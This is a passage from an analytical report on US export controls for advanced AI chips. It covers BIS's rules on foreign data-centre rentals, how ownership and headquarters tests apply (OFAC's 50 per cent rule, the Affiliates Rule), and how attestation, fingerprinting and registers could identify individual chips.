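National Law Review objects that BIS now claims such rentals were always illegal, although the 2023 rule did not expressly mention computing power delivered as a service. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes from the 2009 and 2014 advice that US controls did not previously bar data centres from giving restricted countries remote access. A&O Shearman says that companies from those countries had been able to rent capacity elsewhere, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's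 claims about past deployments "contestable".

BIS has the better argument in some cases. If a Shanghai company arranges for a data centre in Malaysia, uses all of it and leaves the chips in a local firm's name, it is natural to say that the chips are for the Shanghai company. This does not necessarily contradict the 2009 advice, which was about whether selling computing power is an export. On BIS's reading, the violation is shipping the hardware without a licence, so National Law Review's summary that renting to China was always illegal goes too far.

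The exact limit of 50 per cent is much harder to justify. A supplier reading the words "for an entity" in 2024 could have guessed that a tenant with the whole building would trigger the licence requirement, but not that 51 per cent required a licence and 49 per cent did not.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) also added to the confusion with its guidance of 31 May 2026. It confirmed that the headquarters test still applied, but said that genuine data centre operators did not have to stop ongoing use if their activities were otherwise consistent with the EAR. An operator with a Chinese tenant could reasonably have taken this as permission to continue. But BIS can now argue that the assurance did not cover some operators because they were not otherwise complying with the EAR.

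A supplier that shipped servers in 2024 for a data centre with a 60 per cent Chinese tenant may get a lower penalty if it discloses the shipment, but disclosure gives BIS a case in which a company accepted the agency's reading. Staying silent preserves the supplier's legal argument but risks a larger penalty if the argument fails.

### The level of the threshold

WilmerHale call the 12 million threshold "notably low" and compare it with the Diffusion Rule, which would have allowed low-volume orders of more than twice that amount without a licence. The comparison is a little unfair to BIS, because the rule's allowance was for buyers outside the restricted countries, while the new threshold applies to the companies the controls are meant to restrict.

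BIS says it wants to control computing power at a level that can be used to train or run advanced models. A cluster of 758 H100s can do about 1.5 million trillion 8-bit calculations a second at its peak. At 40 per cent of that rate, it would take about six and a half months to reach 10²⁵ calculations. The Jakarta racks could do that in a month. A covered company just below the threshold could therefore still train a large model, given enough time. On national security grounds, one could as easily argue that the threshold is too high.

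The cost of compliance is a better reason to complain. An operator with 2,000 chips and a small staff may have to trace who owns its customers and ask about their clients, just as Amazon would. A data centre with fewer than 758 H100s and no links to others cannot pass the threshold, but its suppliers will probably still ask questions, partly because of the 50 per cent test.

### Data centres inside the United States

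The National Law Review points out that § 744.24 does not cover data centres in the United States, because nobody has exported the chips in them. Under this provision, a supplier needs no licence to rent a Shanghai company 5,000 H100s in Virginia, but may need one to rent it 800 in Malaysia. This difference makes little sense if the danger comes from what the company does with the computing power.

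BIS describes the rule's purpose as controlling computing power in foreign data centres, and a power over exports does not naturally extend further. American courts and investigators can reach an operator in Virginia directly, but investigators need some reason to look at a particular customer. The customer records that the 2024 proposal would have required might have given them one. The Remote Access Security Act would allow BIS to regulate such rentals too.

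For now, the rule gives Chinese companies a reason to rent from American data centres instead of Malaysian ones. Operators in Southeast Asia may well see this as protectionism. One advantage for US investigators is that they could subpoena an American operator's login records without asking another government for help.

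## Headquarters, parent companies and beneficial owners

A tenant counts as a covered company under § 744.24 if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a Group D:5 country. This can be hard to determine because a company can have ties to several places, and the answer depends on which tie the law uses.

### One tenant, six answers

Suppose the tenant in the invented case is a Cayman Islands company, registered by a formation agent. Its managers run it from an office in Singapore. Its only registered shareholder is a law firm in Hong Kong, which holds the shares on behalf of a company in Shanghai. Ms Lin, an engineer who lives in Vancouver, owns 70 per cent of the Shanghai company. An investment fund in Hefei, in eastern China, owns the other 30 per cent, and its agreement with Ms Lin lets it appoint most of the directors.

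| Term | Meaning | For this tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Place of incorporation | Where the company is registered, and whose law created it | The Cayman Islands |
| Headquarters | The place from which managers run the company | Singapore |
| Legal owner | Whoever appears on the share register | The Hong Kong law firm |
| Ultimate parent | The company at the top of the chain of ownership | The Shanghai company, or arguably the Hefei fund |
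| Beneficial owner | The natural person who finally owns or controls the company | Ms Lin |
| Controller | Whoever can direct the company's decisions | The Hefei fund |

The place of incorporation is the easiest of these to check but the least useful here. Alibaba's publicly traded holding company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, but its managers run it from Hangzhou.

A company can control another without owning shares in it. Chinese law restricts foreign ownership in several industries, so Chinese internet companies that raise money in New York often use a *variable interest entity*. Foreign investors buy shares in an offshore company, which has contracts giving it the profits and management of an operating company in China. The offshore company may own no shares in the operating company, so the two would count as unrelated under a test of share ownership.

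### Which facts the EAR use

The chip rules mostly use the headquarters and the ultimate parent, and they apply these tests to shippers and chip designers as well as recipients. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes a licence exception for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor. Shippers can use it only if they are headquartered in the United States or a Group A:5 country and their ultimate parent is not in Macau or a D:5 country. Under the November 2026 rule, a factory that makes advanced chips must check where the chip's designer is located and where the designer's ultimate parent is headquartered, according to National Law Review (2026). Exporters who rely on the five-country provision's exclusion for American companies must name every party's ultimate parent in their monthly reports.

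A company can be located in one country and have its headquarters in another. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023) describes a company located in China but headquartered in the United States or a friendly country. A temporary general licence allows that company to direct a Chinese company to make parts for its chip-making equipment. An American company's laboratory in Beijing would presumably also count as American based on its headquarters.

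BIS does not define "headquartered" or "ultimate parent" in those answers or in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Neither National Law Review nor Jones Day mentions a definition in the November rule. Exporters therefore seem to have only the ordinary meaning of the words to rely on, which is clear enough for Huawei but not for the tenant in the table.

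Under the November rule, the licence requirement depends on the headquarters and the ultimate parent, but the customer checks extend to anyone who owns or controls the customer. Suppose Mr Wu, who lives in Shanghai, personally owns all of a company that others run for him from Singapore. The checks should identify him as the owner. But the company is headquartered in Singapore and has no parent company, and Mr Wu, as a person, has no headquarters.

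Jones Day's summary would still include this company, because it describes the restricted customers as anyone owned or controlled by individuals or entities in those countries. The preamble by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) supports the narrower reading, since it refers to an "ultimate parent company". A supplier that found Mr Wu in its checks would still be wise to ask BIS before shipping a thousand chips.

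### The Treasury's 50 per cent rule

The best-known American ownership test comes from financial sanctions. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of *blocked persons*, the people and companies whose property Americans must freeze. A blocked person could easily set up a new company under another name, so the restrictions also have to cover unlisted companies.

OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014) treats a company as blocked if blocked persons together own 50 per cent or more of it, directly or indirectly. To apply the rule:

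1. Start with the people and companies on the list.
2. For every other company, add up the stakes that they hold in it.
3. If the total is 50 per cent or more, treat that company as if it were on the list.
4. Repeat, counting the newly added companies as owners, until there are no more to add.

Suppose company C is on the list. C owns 60 per cent of B, and B owns 60 per cent of A. The first round adds B, and the second adds A. C's *economic share* of A, meaning the part of A's profits that would reach C if both companies paid everything out, is much smaller than 60 per cent:

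0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36

C would get only $36 of every $100 that A earned, but the rule still covers A. Miller & Chevalier's *OFAC 50 Percent Rule* reproduces an example from the Treasury's published answers with two links of exactly 50 per cent, which makes the economic share 25 per cent. A third 50 per cent link would reduce that share to 12.5 per cent, and the rule would still apply.

This makes sense if the purpose is to find out who controls a company. C can outvote B's other shareholders, and B can outvote A's, so C can usually decide what A does even though most of A's profits go to other people.

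The method can also miss an owner with most of the economic interest. If blocked persons own less than half of a company, OFAC disregards that company's own holdings entirely, as Cleary Gottlieb's *OFAC Issues New Guidance on Entities Owned by Blocked Persons* explains. Suppose C owns 49 per cent of A directly, and also 49 per cent of a holding company that owns the remaining 51 per cent of A. C's economic share is then

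0.49 + (0.49 × 0.51) ≈ 0.74

The rule does not cover A, because it counts only C's direct 49 per cent stake. It can therefore cover an owner with 36 per cent of the profits but not one with 74 per cent.

The 2014 guidance also introduced *aggregation*, which adds together the stakes of different blocked persons. If two blocked firms each own 30 per cent of a company, the rule covers the company because their combined stake is 60 per cent. This applies even if they are rivals who vote against each other. Without aggregation, sanctioned businessmen could avoid the rule by pooling their money in a joint company and keeping each stake below half.

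If one blocked firm owns 49 per cent of a company and has the right to appoint its board, the firm can run the company. The rule still does not cover the company, because the rule depends on ownership alone. OFAC advises caution with such companies and warns that it may put them on the list individually.

| Blocked persons' holdings | Economic share | 50 per cent rule applies? | Would a control test apply? |
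|---|---|---|---|
| C owns 60% of B, and B owns 60% of A | 36% | Yes | Yes, normally |
| Two firms own 30% each | 60% | Yes | Only if they act together |
| One firm owns 49% and appoints the board | 49% | No | Yes |
| C owns 49%, and 49% of the company that owns the rest | 74% | No | Depends on who runs the holding company |

### The Affiliates Rule

BIS adopted the same calculation for export controls in its *Affiliates Rule*, published on 30 September 2025. Until then, restrictions on a company on the Entity List extended to its branches but not to its legally distinct subsidiaries (Federal Register, 2025). Listed companies could set up subsidiaries to buy for them, and BIS had to find and list each one. The new rule automatically covered any foreign company in which parties on the Entity List owned 50 per cent or more. The same threshold applied to companies owned by parties on a list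 of military end users or by some people under Treasury sanctions.

The Affiliates Rule applies only if at least one owner is on one of these lists. The separate headquarters test applies to any company with a Chinese parent, whether or not the parent is on a list, but it covers only advanced chips and related items.

BIS gives an example of aggregated ownership. Company A is on the Entity List with a presumption of denial and owns 35 per cent of company C. Company B is on the list with a milder review policy and owns 15 per cent of C. Together they own half of C, so C faces the stricter terms that apply to A. C owns half of company D, so D faces the same terms. BIS adds that C would face the same terms if A and B swapped percentages. A's economic share of D would then be 7.5 per cent, but A's listing would still determine the licence terms for all of D's purchases.

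The rule does not cover a company that a party on the Entity List controls with a 49 per cent stake. BIS treats a significant minority stake, or directors who sit on both boards, as a red flag that calls for further checks. It can also add such a company to the Entity List by name. BIS asked for comments on whether to lower the threshold below 50 per cent.

The blacklisted firm Inspur reportedly owns a third of the parent of Aivres, the Californian company that sold the Jakarta racks. That stake is too small to trigger the Affiliates Rule unless other owners are also on a list. Even a majority stake would not bring Aivres itself under the rule, because the rule covers only foreign entities, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* points out.

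### A rule suspended for rare earths

The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks before BIS (2025) suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 under a trade truce with China. In return, Beijing suspended its export restrictions on rare earths, metals needed for magnets and electronics. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* adds that China would issue general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers.

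In November 2026 BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, when the extended truce is also due to end. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) gives no reason for the extension, and BIS had still not considered the public comments on the original rule. As of early December 2026 the rule remains suspended, and it will take effect again in January unless BIS acts again. It would then apply to any foreign company at least half owned by Megaspeed, which has been on the Entity List since November.

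Law firms disagree about what exporters must do in the meantime. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) says that one duty still applies. This is Red Flag 29, under which an exporter who cannot determine an Entity List party's stake in a customer must resolve the question before shipping. That reading is hard to reconcile with BIS's notice, which suspends the Affiliates Rule's amendments to part 732 of the EAR, where the rule added Red Flag 29. Checking ownership is still sensible for anyone signing a contract that runs past January 2027.

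In 2025 BIS called its old standard insufficient to protect national security. Six weeks later it suspended the rule that had replaced that standard, in exchange for minerals, although nothing about the subsidiaries had changed. The exchange may have been worthwhile, but an exporter who wants to know whether a subsidiary will be restricted next year has to follow trade negotiations as well as share registers.

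### Where ownership information comes from

An ownership test needs reliable information about owners, and the international standard for collecting it was written for other purposes. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, requires countries to ensure their authorities can find out who owns and controls companies. Countries may set the minimum stake that makes someone a beneficial owner, but it cannot exceed 25 per cent. If nobody meets the ownership or control tests, the company names a senior manager instead.

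A beneficial ownership register with a 25 per cent threshold works well for finding a single majority owner, but it can miss small owners who together hold a majority. If three people in Shanghai each own 20 per cent of a company, they own 60 per cent together, yet the register may name none of them. The ordinary share register would list them if they held the shares themselves, but not if a law firm held the shares for them.

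Most exporters cannot consult the better registers. Britain's is open to everyone, but only public authorities can use Singapore's central register of companies' controllers. In the European Union, the Court of Justice in 2022 struck down a rule that gave the general public access, because it interfered too much with owners' privacy. A 2024 directive opens the registers to people with a "legitimate interest", such as journalists who investigate money laundering and businesses that want to avoid dealing with launderers. Member states had until July 2026 to apply this part of the directive. An American server maker checking a Dublin tenant for export control purposes does not clearly have a legitimate interest.

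The United States has begun to collect less information about who owns companies. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States. Foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report their owners, except American ones. Exporters lost little directly, because they could not search the database even before the change. But the government lost a way to check what exporters tell it, just before BIS began to ask for the names of ultimate parents in monthly reports. This matters little for Amazon, whose ownership is public, but more for a small Delaware company that claims an American parent and wants 2,000 chips for a data centre in Malaysia.

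BIS suggests that exporters use private screening services, which build ownership databases from registers, company accounts and news reports. These services save a great deal of work, but their databases have the same gaps as their sources. If one company in a chain of five is in a country that does not publish shareholders, the search stops there unless the customer supplies the missing document. A dishonest customer can falsify that document, just as it can falsify a delivery address.

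### A move to Singapore

Suppose a Chinese AI company moves its chief executive and finance department to Singapore, creates a Singapore parent company for the group, and leaves 500 engineers in Shanghai. Such a move is not necessarily evasive, since the company may want foreign investors or better access to foreign markets. The online retailer Shein, for example, was founded in Nanjing and has its headquarters in Singapore.

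Whether the company remains covered depends on what "headquartered" means. The Supreme Court considered a similar question in *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), which concerned where a company has its principal place of business. The answer affects whether a federal court can hear the company's case. The court chose the "nerve center", the place from which senior officers direct the company, and warned that an office directors visit only for board meetings does not count. BIS does not have to use that definition for chips, but it would be a sensible one, and it would expose companies that move their headquarters to Singapore in name only.

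A genuine move to Singapore would pass this test, because the company's decisions would be made there. On the preamble's wording, it could then rent any number of chips without any of them counting towards the 12 million threshold, even if everyone logging in were in Shanghai. The Chinese authorities could still put pressure on 500 engineers and their families. (If the Shanghai office is a separate company and signs the rental contract itself, BIS could say that company is headquartered in China.) Jones Day's summary also includes customers *located* in the restricted countries, which would close most of this gap, but the preamble does not mention them.

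### A spin-off

Suppose instead that the Shanghai company moves its model-training team into a new Singapore company and sells 51 per cent of it to three former managers. The new company no longer obviously has a Chinese parent. The customer checks should still find the remaining 49 per cent stake, but the supplier could still be unsure whether it needs a licence.

Sanctions officials have long dealt with owners who sell on paper but stay in charge. OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) lists signs of a sham sale. The price may be far below market value, or the buyer may be a relative, a close associate or someone with no experience of the business. The transfer may come shortly before or after the owner goes on the sanctions list, and the old owner may stay involved in decisions. None of these signs is decisive alone. A sale at a fair price to an unrelated buyer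 in a competitive market is evidence that the transfer was genuine.

In one OFAC case, the Russian billionaire Vladimir Potanin transferred a Cypriot company to four foundations in Liechtenstein, each for the benefit of one of his young children. On paper he no longer owned the company. OFAC concluded that he had kept an interest in the foundations, and it stopped their money from passing through American banks. In another case, which is closer to a spin-off, a company under sanctions for drug trafficking reappeared under a new name with new nominal owners and carried on the same business.

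A regulator applying this approach to the Singapore company would ask what the former managers paid, where they got the money, and whether the Shanghai company still chooses which models to train. If the Shanghai company lent the managers the purchase price and takes every model they produce, the sale has changed very little. If a Korean competitor bought the whole Singapore company at auction, it is now just a Korean subsidiary with some Chinese staff.

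WilmerHale's *50 Percent is Not Enough* (2026) contrasts the advisory with OFAC's earlier guidance, which consistently stressed ownership. OFAC has also looked beyond ownership in its enforcement. Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule* discusses OFAC's $1,092,000 settlement with a lawyer who had managed a trust connected to a Russian oligarch. The lawyer had obtained legal advice that the trust did not appear to be blocked, but OFAC said he should have known from his own dealings that the oligarch still controlled the trust's decisions through a proxy.

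The advisory does not have the force of law, and it interprets sanctions on property, which cover almost any kind of interest in an asset, so it does not settle what "ultimate parent" means for a chip exporter. Its questions are still a better test of a spin-off than an ownership percentage is, but they take much longer to answer, and an overseas supplier will rarely see the loan agreement.

### A fund with many investors

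In a typical investment fund, a *general partner* makes the decisions and *limited partners* put up most of the money. Suppose a fund owns a data centre tenant. Sixty Chinese investors have each contributed 1 per cent of the fund's capital, and the general partner is an independent firm in Singapore.

Together the investors account for 60 per cent of the money, but none of them can tell the tenant what to do. If none is on a list, the Affiliates Rule would not count them. The fund probably has no Chinese parent for the purposes of § 744.24, and a beneficial ownership register would not name investors with 1 per cent each. This result is reasonable because sixty unconnected investors with no vote pose little threat. Conversely, a company run from Hangzhou is still Chinese under the headquarters test even if most of its shareholders are American.

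If a fund has a general partner in Shanghai and sixty Canadian investors, the general partner may own only 2 per cent of the fund and still make all its decisions. A control test would cover such a fund even though Chinese ownership falls below the threshold of a 50 per cent rule.

It is hard to verify that passive investors really are passive. In December 2025, OFAC settled with IPI Partners, a Chicago private equity firm, over investments it had accepted from a sanctioned Russian oligarch. The firm's senior leaders knew that the money was his, and OFAC found that they had reason to know he made the investment decisions himself. A list of investors and their percentage stakes would not have revealed that arrangement, but people inside the firm could have.

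### A foreign firm working for a Chinese client

When the Irish-owned company in Dublin trains a model for its Shanghai client, ownership checks won't reveal the client, however thorough they are, because the company's shareholders, directors and headquarters are all Irish. The words "to or for" in § 744.24 still cover the arrangement, but they apply to the customer's work rather than its owners.

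A Shanghai-owned company in Dublin might train a model that reads X-rays for an Irish hospital. The company counts as a covered company because of its parent, even if the parent never sees the model.

### Whether ownership is a fair test

These two Dublin companies illustrate the main objection to ownership tests, which is that a company's ownership does not show what the company has done or how much danger it poses. A rule about conduct would restrict the firm that trains a model for missile designers but not the hospital's supplier.

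Defenders of the test answer that regulators usually learn of a customer's conduct too late, when the customer already has its finished model and there is nothing left to control. They also argue that an owner can change what a company does. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and a Shanghai parent that received such a demand could pass it on to its Dublin subsidiary. Under § 744.24 the parent's nationality leads to a case-by-case licence review, in which the X-ray company can explain what it does.

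This is a good argument for testing control but a weaker one for the 50 per cent line, which covers a company with two quarrelling 30 per cent shareholders and misses one whose 49 per cent shareholder picks the board. The usual defence of the line is that an exporter can add up percentages from documents, whereas a test of "control" invites years of argument about informal influence. That is probably right for routine trade, provided that BIS can still name individual companies that are controlled by other means.

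The other objection is that the Affiliates Rule burdens firms that have done nothing wrong. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adopts 50% ‘Affiliates’ Rule Across Entity List* calls the duty to investigate customers' owners "eye-popping". An exporter can be liable even without knowing that a party on the Entity List owned half of its customer, and the government's combined list of restricted parties would no longer be complete. The rule also affects customers, and hospitals get no special treatment, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*, though the firm thinks BIS was referring to military hospitals and the like.

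BIS answers that exporters already trace owners to comply with the Treasury's rule, so they have the software and the experience. This is partly true, but the Entity List contains different companies, whose subsidiaries exporters must also find. BIS also expects the main change to the Entity List to produce only 170 extra licence applications a year. That figure excludes the much larger number of checks that find no problem, and the sales that cautious exporters give up because they cannot find out who owns the buyer.

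A company that falls under the rule because of its owners can ask BIS to exclude it. The committee that decides these requests can add companies to the Entity List by majority vote, but it can change an entry only by unanimous vote. A harmless subsidiary therefore needs every department on the committee to agree to its exclusion.

The burden of tracing owners is easier to justify for AI chips than for most goods. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, the 758 H100s that pass the threshold cost about $23 million, so spending a few thousand dollars to trace the tenant's owners adds little. But the Affiliates Rule would apply to everything that an owner's listing covers, which for many companies is every item subject to the EAR, so a small manufacturer selling a $5,000 pump would have to trace the buyer's owners as carefully as a company selling a data centre.

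## Device identity: what a chip can prove about itself

A company can move its headquarters, sell a subsidiary or change its name within weeks, and any of these can change which rules apply to its chips. A duty attached to the individual chip would still apply after such a change, but only if a regulator can tell one H200 from another that looks and performs almost exactly like it.

### Serial numbers, keys and fingerprints

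Manufacturers normally give each chip or server a serial number. Bloomberg used one to trace the rack in Shanghai to its builder, which worked because nobody had altered the number. Anyone who has seen a serial number can print it on another label or type it into a form, so a company that sends in a thousand correct numbers has not shown that it has a thousand chips.

A *secret key* is much harder to copy. It is a very large number that the manufacturer fixes in the chip, and in normal operation it never leaves the chip. It has a matching public key, which anyone may know. The chip uses the secret key to add a *digital signature* to a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature came from the holder of the secret key.

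A *fingerprint* is a set of measurements of a chip's hardware. Chips of the same model differ slightly because manufacturing is never perfectly uniform, and some of these differences affect how quickly parts of the chip respond. Fingerprinting doesn't require adding anything to the chip, but someone has to measure the chip in advance to provide a baseline for later comparisons.

| | Serial number | Secret key | Fingerprint |
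|---|---|---|---|
| What distinguishes the chip | A number on a label or in its software | A number hidden in the hardware | Small physical differences |
| How to check it | Read the number | Verify a signature | Run a test and compare the results |
| What the checker needs first | A list of the numbers sold | The maker's certificate | Earlier results from the same chip |
| Who could imitate the chip | Anyone who has seen the number | Anyone who has obtained the key | Anyone who can predict the results or has copied them |

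### How attestation works

Nvidia (2025) defines device attestation as a process in which a device proves its authenticity or identity to another party, including that nobody has tampered with its hardware or software. Suppose BIS wants to check one of the chips in the Malaysian data centre. The exchange would go roughly like this:

1. The verifier, here a BIS computer, generates a long random number (a *nonce*) and sends it to the chip.
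2. The chip measures its own software by calculating a *hash*, a short string that changes completely if anyone alters even one character of the program.
3. The chip signs the nonce and the measurement together with its secret key. It sends back the signature, the measurement and a certificate, in which Nvidia vouches that the public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip.
4. The verifier checks Nvidia's signature on the certificate, and checks that Nvidia has not revoked it.
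5. The verifier uses the public key to check the chip's signature, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the measurement with the values that Nvidia publishes for approved software.

The cryptographic part comes down to two operations, where "‖" means that one item follows the other:

signature = Sign(secret key, nonce ‖ measurement)

Verify(public key, nonce ‖ measurement, signature) = valid or invalid

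Without the nonce, an operator could record one valid response, sell the chip and replay the recording at every later check. A fresh random number for each check makes the recording useless, because its signature covers a different number.

The measurement matters because altered software might misuse the key or report false information. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* shows how this works on BlueField-3, a network processor. Its certificates contain one hash for the hardware configuration and the first software to load, and another for the software that runs afterwards, so a verifier can see which layer has changed.

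### What Nvidia's chips support

Nvidia developed attestation for its AI chips to reassure customers, not to help regulators. A bank that rents chips may want proof that the data centre's operator cannot read its data, and Nvidia sells this protection as *confidential computing*. Nertney (2023) explained it to early H100 users in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), an independent study, found it in the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and described it as expected in the Blackwell generation. According to Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*, attesting a single chip now works identically in both generations and uses the same software.

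A check produces a digitally signed list of statements. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists some of them, including the nonce, whether the overall check succeeded, when certificates expire, and the reason for any revocation. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows the necessary key is already in the processors. A rule about chip identity would therefore not require new hardware, at least for recent Nvidia data centre chips.

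A failed check does not prove wrongdoing. Nvidia warns that a legitimate repair can make a Hopper chip fail. When part of the chip's memory is faulty, a diagnostic procedure can permanently disable that part. The chip then works normally but has a different hardware measurement, which some older versions of Nvidia's driver software do not recognise as valid. A regulator that treated every failure as tampering would wrongly accuse companies that had only repaired their chips.

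Someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key and use it to make another device respond in the chip's place.

### Fingerprints from 24 chips

For this reason, *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes replacing the key with a fingerprint. Tee and Happel tested the idea on 24 Nvidia H200 chips rented through a cloud service, so the test needs no special equipment or change to the chip.

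Their method makes parts of the chip race each other. An H200 has more than a hundred *streaming multiprocessors*, units that calculate side by side. In each round, one thread of work on each unit reads a shared counter and increases it by one, so the value it reads shows its place in the order. Small hardware differences affect which unit reads the counter first, so the pattern of orderings over many rounds differs from chip to chip.

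A single fixed race would have the same weakness as attestation without a nonce, since an operator could save the result and sell the chip. The program therefore starts from a number called a *seed*, which determines which threads take part and how long each waits. A different seed gives a different fingerprint. Before the chip is sold, someone runs the program with many seeds and stores the results. Afterwards, the verifier sends one unused seed at a time and compares the new result with the stored ones.

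To compare two fingerprints, Tee and Happel add up the differences between their values:

distance = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|

In a toy example with three-value fingerprints, a chip that gives (4, 7, 5) is at distance 1 from a stored result of (3, 7, 5) and 9 from one of (6, 2, 7). The verifier would choose the chip with the closer stored result.

The experiment used two seeds and ten runs for each chip and seed, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. Tee and Happel stored the results of eight of every ten runs and tried to identify the chip from the other two. From a single run, they identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 97.3 to 99.5 per cent). When they used the better match of two runs, they identified every chip correctly (interval 98.5 to 100 per cent).

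These are good results for a first attempt, but a data centre is much larger. If the single-run error rate stayed at 1.2 per cent, a check of 10,000 chips would produce about 120 errors. Paired runs had a perfect score, but their true error rate could still be 1.5 per cent, which would mean 150 errors. More runs should help if the errors are independent, but a chip that is running hot or wearing out might give odd results every time. Tee and Happel have not yet shown that fingerprints remain stable after transport, after a restart and at different temperatures.

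The experiment also differs from a regulator's check because it matched each result to the nearest of 24 known chips, so even a chip from outside the group would have been matched to one of them. A regulator checking a particular chip needs to set a maximum distance and reject any result beyond it. If the limit is too strict, honest operators will fail, and if it is too loose, a substitute chip may pass.

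Fingerprints also have to be collected in advance. At eight runs of 2.9 seconds per seed, preparing for one check a day over five years would take almost 12 hours for each chip, and preparing for weekly checks would take less than two. The stored results must stay secret, because a thief who had them could respond to the checks without having the chip. Tee and Happel add that nobody should be able to simulate the chip quickly enough to pass. Establishing that would take repeated attempts to break the method.

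### Other fingerprints, and what they distinguish

Other experiments measure how long each multiprocessor takes to fetch data from a shared cache inside the chip. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) compares two chips of the same model. Their average times were almost identical, at 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles. But the times of individual multiprocessors differed between the chips by a standard deviation of 12.4 cycles, against measurement noise of 0.006, and a classifier separated the two chips every time. The differences probably arise partly because Nvidia enables only 142 of the design's 144 multiprocessors, and not always the same ones.

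*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) also reports 100 per cent accuracy for two Blackwell chips. This is less impressive because the RTX 5090 had 170 multiprocessors and the RTX PRO 6000 had 188, so counting multiprocessors would have been enough to tell them apart. The paper acknowledges that such a comparison does not show that two chips of the same model can be distinguished.

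*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses a fingerprint that identifies only the chip model. Different models round numbers slightly differently in long calculations, so the results can be used to tell which model ran them. This could reveal that an operator had replaced its H200s with something cheaper, but not that it had sold one H200 and replaced it with another. The H200 and L40 experiments are more relevant to a register of individual chips, but both are small.

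### What a register would record

Proposals to track individual AI chips are several years old. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) set out a system for verifying agreed limits on AI training, which included monitoring the chip supply so that nobody could build up a large untracked stock. *Report: Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, written before the US election of November 2024, proposed that BIS run a registration and reporting system for high-end chips and track their ownership abroad. According to the report, this would reduce smuggling, but BIS would need more funding to enforce it.

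*OHGOOD: A Coordination Body for Compute Governance* would give the job to an international non-profit organisation instead. The organisation would record when a company makes a chip, transfers it, rents it out or destroys it. For one chip in the invented case, with made-up dates, the entries might look like this:

| Date | Event | Holder after the event | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | A factory in Taiwan makes the chip | The American designer | The designer |
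| March 2027 | The designer sells it | The Singapore company | Both companies |
| April 2027 | The Singapore company installs it in Malaysia | The Singapore company | The Singapore company |
| June 2027 | The firm with the Shanghai parent rents it | The Singapore company | The Singapore company |
| February 2031 | The chip fails and a recycler destroys it | Nobody | The recycler |

Sales are fairly easy to record, because a chip may have only two or three owners. Rentals are harder, because a cloud operator can give a customer different chips every hour, and a register that followed every change would fill up with entries that nobody would read. It would make more sense to record only long rentals of many chips, which are also the ones a customer could use to train a large model.

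Malaysia made the newest request for such information. On 1 December 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament that officials "do not even know who is importing these chips", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He has asked the United States for a list of the importers so that his government can create registry records and monitor whether equipment leaves again. With that list, Malaysian customs would know whom to ask, but they would need the chips' identities to notice that an importer had shown them the same ones twice.

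Double counting is a realistic problem. Suppose an operator should have 1,000 chips at each of two sites but has secretly sold half of the total. It can show inspectors 1,000 chips at one site in June, truck them to the other site, and show them again in July. Both counts would be correct. With a register and attestation, the July inspectors could tell from the signatures that these were the chips counted in June.

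### The number on a ship

Merchant ships have long had a permanent identity of this kind. A ship can change its name, owner and flag (the country whose law governs it) several times in a decade, but its seven-digit number under the scheme of the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, stays with the hull until the ship is scrapped. A port official can use the number to look up the ship's earlier names and flags.

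A ship's identification number lets officials connect records that would otherwise seem to belong to different ships, though it doesn't establish who owns the ship or which law applies to it. A chip register could similarly connect the records of a server that passes from a bankrupt data centre to a dealer and then to a new buyer.

Sanctioned oil traders have exploited a weakness in ship numbering by giving tankers the numbers of scrapped ships. A chip's secret key protects better than a painted number, but a chip register would still need reliable reports of which chips no longer exist.

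### What the monthly reports contain

To use the five-country provision's exclusion for American companies, sellers must file monthly reports under § 743.10 of the EAR, but these reports fall well short of a register. According to K&L Gates, they cover the parties and their ultimate parents, the ultimate destination, any additional end users, the classification number, the product name and SKU, the TPP, the quantity and the date. Reports are due by the first business day of the following month.

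An SKU, or stock-keeping unit, is a code for a type of product, so a thousand identical H200 boards share one SKU. The list contains no serial numbers or keys. The "detailed product information" that WilmerHale mentions therefore describes the model, not the individual chip.

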